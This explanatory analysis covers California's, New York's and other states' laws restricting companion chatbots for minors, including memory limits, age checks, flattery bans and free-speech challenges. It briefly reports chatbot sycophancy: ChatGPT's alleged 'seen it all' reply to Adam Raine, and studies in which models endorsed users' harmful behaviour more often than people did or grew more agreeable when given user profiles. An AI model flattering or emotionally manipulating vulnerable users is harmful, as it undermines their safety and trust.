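Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's first companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), on 13 October 2025. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The lawyers Eichen and Leong point out in *Adam's Law* (2026) that a company need not have designed its chatbot for companionship, so the definition probably includes some general-purpose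 chatbots.

SB 243 requires every operator to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The law doesn't restrict memory. An operator that never learned a user's age could avoid the extra duties.

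California lawmakers also passed a stricter bill in 2025, AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsom vetoed it. In his message, reproduced in a California Legislature document, he objected to "such broad restrictions" and feared they could unintentionally keep minors from using these tools altogether.

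Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure. They dropped it after other campaigners said the legislature should handle the issue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Lawmakers built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

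Under SB 1119, operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. Apps will mostly determine age by receiving an age band from the phone's operating system or app store. Where that is impossible, as in a web browser, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the proposed regulations under that law allow facial age estimation and identity documents, but don't accept a user's own statement of age.

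Giving everyone the protections doesn't avoid age checks entirely. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) bars the operator from changing the default settings unless it actually knows that the user is an adult. An adult who wanted the chatbot to remember her would therefore have to show that she is an adult.

A company that excludes minors must still determine users' ages and publish its method, but it is exempt from the requirements for parental controls, risk assessments and audits. This may tempt smaller companies to set a minimum age of 18, and teenagers would then lose homework help as well as companionship.

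Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. However, SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's three duties for known minors and sets no later date for that change, so the deletion appears to take effect on 1 January 2027. If so, neither law will require break reminders for minors in California during the six months between those dates.

### What California restricts

Under SB 1119, from July 2027, an operator that allows minors must turn off "persistent conversational memory", the use of earlier conversations in later ones. It must also turn off push notifications and limit minors to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

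ChatGPT currently leaves saved memories on for many teenagers unless a linked parent turns them off. SB 1119 would reverse this default, so a teenager who unlinked her account from a parent's would have memory off and gain nothing by unlinking.

The law treats users aged 16 and 17 differently. For them, an old chat that the user can choose to continue doesn't count as persistent memory, provided that the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The law also appears to let operators leave memory on by default at this age if they have effective controls, such as one that stops memory from bringing up earlier conversations on topics that pose a higher risk to minors.

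The girl who fell out with Jess is 15, so in a new chat on Thursday the chatbot could not by default use what she had said about the quarrel on Monday. She might also be unable to reopen Monday's chat, because the exception for old chats starts at 16. Dividing teenagers at 16 fits the evidence on development better than putting them all in one tier.

Some uses of stored information are exempt at any age, including those needed for safety or for a user's preferences, such as educational settings. A note that a student is dyslexic would probably qualify as a preference, but a note about Jess would be exempt only if it was needed to keep the girl safe.

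The June 2026 version of the bill would have made operators delete minors' conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. The final law lets operators keep the conversations but restricts how the chatbot uses them. In some cases, such as when the operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat, it requires operators to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm for at least three years. The final law therefore addresses the argument about dependence more than the argument about privacy, though separate provisions ban selling minors' personal information and using their chats to target ads.

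Its condition for older teenagers rests on another concern, that memory could weaken a chatbot's safety measures. In tests by Jain and colleagues and by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, profiles made some models more agreeable. These results support the concern better than the experiments support a link between memory and dependence.

SB 1119 also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

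- expressing romantic interest in a minor, or claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion;
- encouraging a minor to rely on it for emotional support, or suggesting that she needs to return often;
- claiming to understand a minor because of a special relationship with her;
- discouraging her from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult;
- using excessive praise that is out of proportion to the context.

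The third item would cover the message in which, according to the Raines, ChatGPT told Adam it had "seen it all". It would apply whether or not the chatbot could draw on memory, so it would address this kind of reply more directly than turning memory off.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can also sue over actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The first independent audits are due by 2029, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

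### New York's twelve barred features

New York's first AI companion law has applied since November 2025. WSHU (2025) reported that the law requires companies to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. It does not distinguish between adults and minors.

The second, S9051B, does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI system that a user can talk or write to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it includes ChatGPT and Gemini as well as companion apps. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, and it exempts customer service bots and research or technical tools only if they can't discuss anything else.

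The table paraphrases the twelve features in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The examples illustrate what each might rule out.

| Barred feature | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions | Playing a waiter in a French lesson |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | "I'm your tutor" |
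| Presenting personal opinions or emotional appeals as its own | "I think the first ending was better" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Calling a weak essay brilliant |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "You seem sad today" |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Asking on Thursday about a quarrel mentioned on Monday |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | "I missed you last night" |
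| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general adds them by regulation | None yet |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Writing a plan for extreme fasting |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | "Don't tell your mum about this" |
| Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | Prolonging a chat instead of giving a crisis number |
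| Sexually explicit material | Erotic roleplay |

The sixth feature is the limit on memory, which covers information about the user's mental or physical health or wellbeing, and "matters personal to the user". It is stricter than California's rule in one respect, because parents can't turn this kind of memory back on. It also applies equally to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

The 12-hour limit may even apply within a single chat. If the girl reopened Monday's conversation on Thursday, the model would be using personal information more than 12 hours old. A company might have to remove the old messages from the context or stop minors from continuing old chats.

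Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The text that lawmakers passed, however, bars a chatbot from using such information and does not require the company to delete it. A chatbot could therefore stop mentioning a teenager's eating disorder while the company still held everything she had said about it.

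Supporters had mainly argued that using such information imitates friendship. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, lists user data among the ways to simulate companionship. The sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*, mentions emotional connections with minors. The bill's limit on memory thus rests on much the same reasoning as the five-step argument about dependence.

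New York's memory limit, unlike California's, has no exception for safety. The law might therefore forbid a safety system that connects warning signs from different conversations, if that system counts as a feature of the chatbot. The attorney general could clarify this through regulations, but companies had only about nine weeks between the law's signing and the date it took effect.

S9051B also requires an operator to establish, by a permitted method, that a user isn't a minor before providing the barred features. The operator can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

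### Other states

Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws before these two laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Most add protections for minors, such as blocking sexually explicit content and discouraging emotional manipulation. Tobey and colleagues do not list limits on memory among the common requirements.

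The table covers the ten states other than California and New York.

| State | In force | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 2026 | Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts; no exemption for business chatbots |
| Colorado | 2027 | Companies must use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age |
| Connecticut | 2027 | No companion chatbot for minors if it is foreseeably capable of specified harmful interactions |
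| Georgia | 2027 | Age estimation only where proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content |
| Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | 2027 | Cover chatbots that simulate human conversation, even without a lasting relationship |
| Oregon | 2027 | Further help, based on clinical practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | No extra duties for minors |
| Washington | 2027 | Chatbots must not claim to be human to any user |

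Connecticut adopted much the same approach as the bill Newsom vetoed. Researchers may be able to test his fear that companies would withdraw their chatbots from teenagers by checking whether they do so there but not in neighbouring states.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than any of these state laws by banning AI companions for minors nationwide and requiring chatbot companies to verify users' ages. Congress hasn't enacted it. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI, while President Trump has warned states not to regulate it.

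The FTC has used its existing powers to investigate companion chatbots. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested for harm to minors, made money from engagement, used what users said in conversations and enforced their age limits. The FTC can demand such information for a general study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could be valuable because the companies have data that outside researchers lack on chatbot memory, time spent and errors in identifying users' ages.

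States can also sue under general consumer protection law. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Such suits don't require a statute on companion chatbots, but the state has to establish in each case what the company did wrong, whereas California and New York now set out the forbidden conduct in advance.

### Vague terms and lost benefits

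New York bars flattery without saying how much praise counts as flattery. Telling a nervous 13-year-old that she has asked a good question could be flattery, encouragement or a statement of fact. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

California's lawmakers struggled with the same problem. The June version of SB 1119 barred "excessively sycophantic" replies and defined them by their likely effect on a user's autonomy. Under the final version, the test is whether praise is excessive and out of proportion to the context. That still requires judgement, but it allows a chatbot to praise good work. California requires companies only to take reasonable measures to prevent such replies, while New York forbids them to provide the feature at all. Read strictly, New York's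 rule would be almost impossible to satisfy, since even the best model in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test occasionally agreed when it shouldn't have.

The California committee cites a study which found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. In the same study, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. These findings are a good reason to discourage sycophancy, but a company can't use them to determine which sentences are illegal.

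The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill covered far too many products. An earlier state law covered only systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship, partly by retaining data from earlier interactions. The new bill's definition covered nearly every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. Lawmakers later changed the term from "advanced chatbot" to "covered AI companion" but kept essentially the same definition.

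Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York bill, answered business opposition by citing deaths such as Adam Raine's. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, he said lawmakers could no longer tell parents "we are not taking the safety of their children seriously." Such deaths are a strong reason to bar instructions for suicide and advice to keep suicidal thoughts secret, but a much weaker reason to stop a chatbot from playing a waiter in a French lesson or giving its opinion of a story.

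The broad definition has the advantage of covering teenagers who seek company from general-purpose chatbots. New York could have kept it and narrowed the list of restricted features instead, for example by allowing educational roleplay.

In California, business groups complained that SB 1119 was too prescriptive. TechNet, a technology association, said the bill overlapped with SB 243, and another group said it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The final law partly meets both objections by removing SB 243's separate duties for minors and exempting smaller companies from audits for several years. It also expressly allows chatbots to give minors age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, which reduces the risk that companies will block those subjects as a precaution.

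### Adults' privacy

Both laws make adults prove their age to get features they could previously use without doing so. Under New York's law, if a 45-year-old refused, the chatbot couldn't use what she had told it about her diabetes the day before or play a romantic character with human feelings.

New York's lawmakers tried to limit what users must reveal to prove their age. A company must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without a government document or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company may use the information only to establish the user's age and must delete it immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires the company to keep it. These rules would reduce the damage from a leak like Discord's, but they don't help adults whom a facial estimate misclassifies as teenagers if they have no suitable document.

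California's age bands reveal less about a user, but they are only as accurate as the age that the user or a parent entered when setting up the device.

### Free speech and the courts

No court appears to have decided yet whether a companion-chatbot law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. Judges have disagreed about similar laws on social media.

In February 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked Virginia from enforcing a default one-hour limit on social media for under-16s, less than two months after it took effect. The judge thought NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, would probably win its First Amendment challenge (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). California's limits on chatbot sessions look vulnerable to the same argument because they also restrict how long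 a minor can read and write lawful material.

MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports a more divided result in Nebraska. In June, a judge blocked the state's rules on age verification and parental consent for social media but left in place a requirement for a dashboard that lets parents monitor a minor's account. Parental monitoring tools may therefore survive legal challenges that block age checks.

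Ohio had more success that month, when the federal appeals court for its region upheld the state's social media law for minors. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts critical of such laws, Masnick and Gellis say the court accepted a one-sided account of the harms. They also connect the ruling to the Supreme Court's 2025 decision to allow age verification for pornographic sites. They had warned that other courts would extend that decision to ordinary websites.

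States could find limits on chatbots easier to defend than limits on social media, because a limit on Instagram keeps teenagers from other people's posts, while a limit on a chatbot restricts text that a company's software generates. But users also write to chatbots, and people have a right to receive information as well as to express themselves. A company could also argue that a ban on chatbots stating opinions targets the content of speech, and courts usually examine such restrictions very strictly.

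The limits on memory seem easier to defend because they don't depend on the opinion a chatbot expresses, but a court could still strike them down. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of prescription records for marketing, treating the limit on using data as a limit on speech. New York would have to explain why a chatbot may discuss a girl's quarrel when she mentions it but may not use that information in a conversation days later. Evidence that memory harms minors would make this much easier to justify.

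NetChoice also sued New York in November 2026 over the SAFE for Kids Act, the state's law on addictive social media feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). New York's chatbot law, S9051B, borrows its methods for checking age from that Act, but it might still work if NetChoice won, because it sets its own requirements for age checks when the Act's regulations aren't in effect. Both S9051B and SB 1119 also provide that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, so New York's limit on memory could survive even if a court struck down its ban on flattery.
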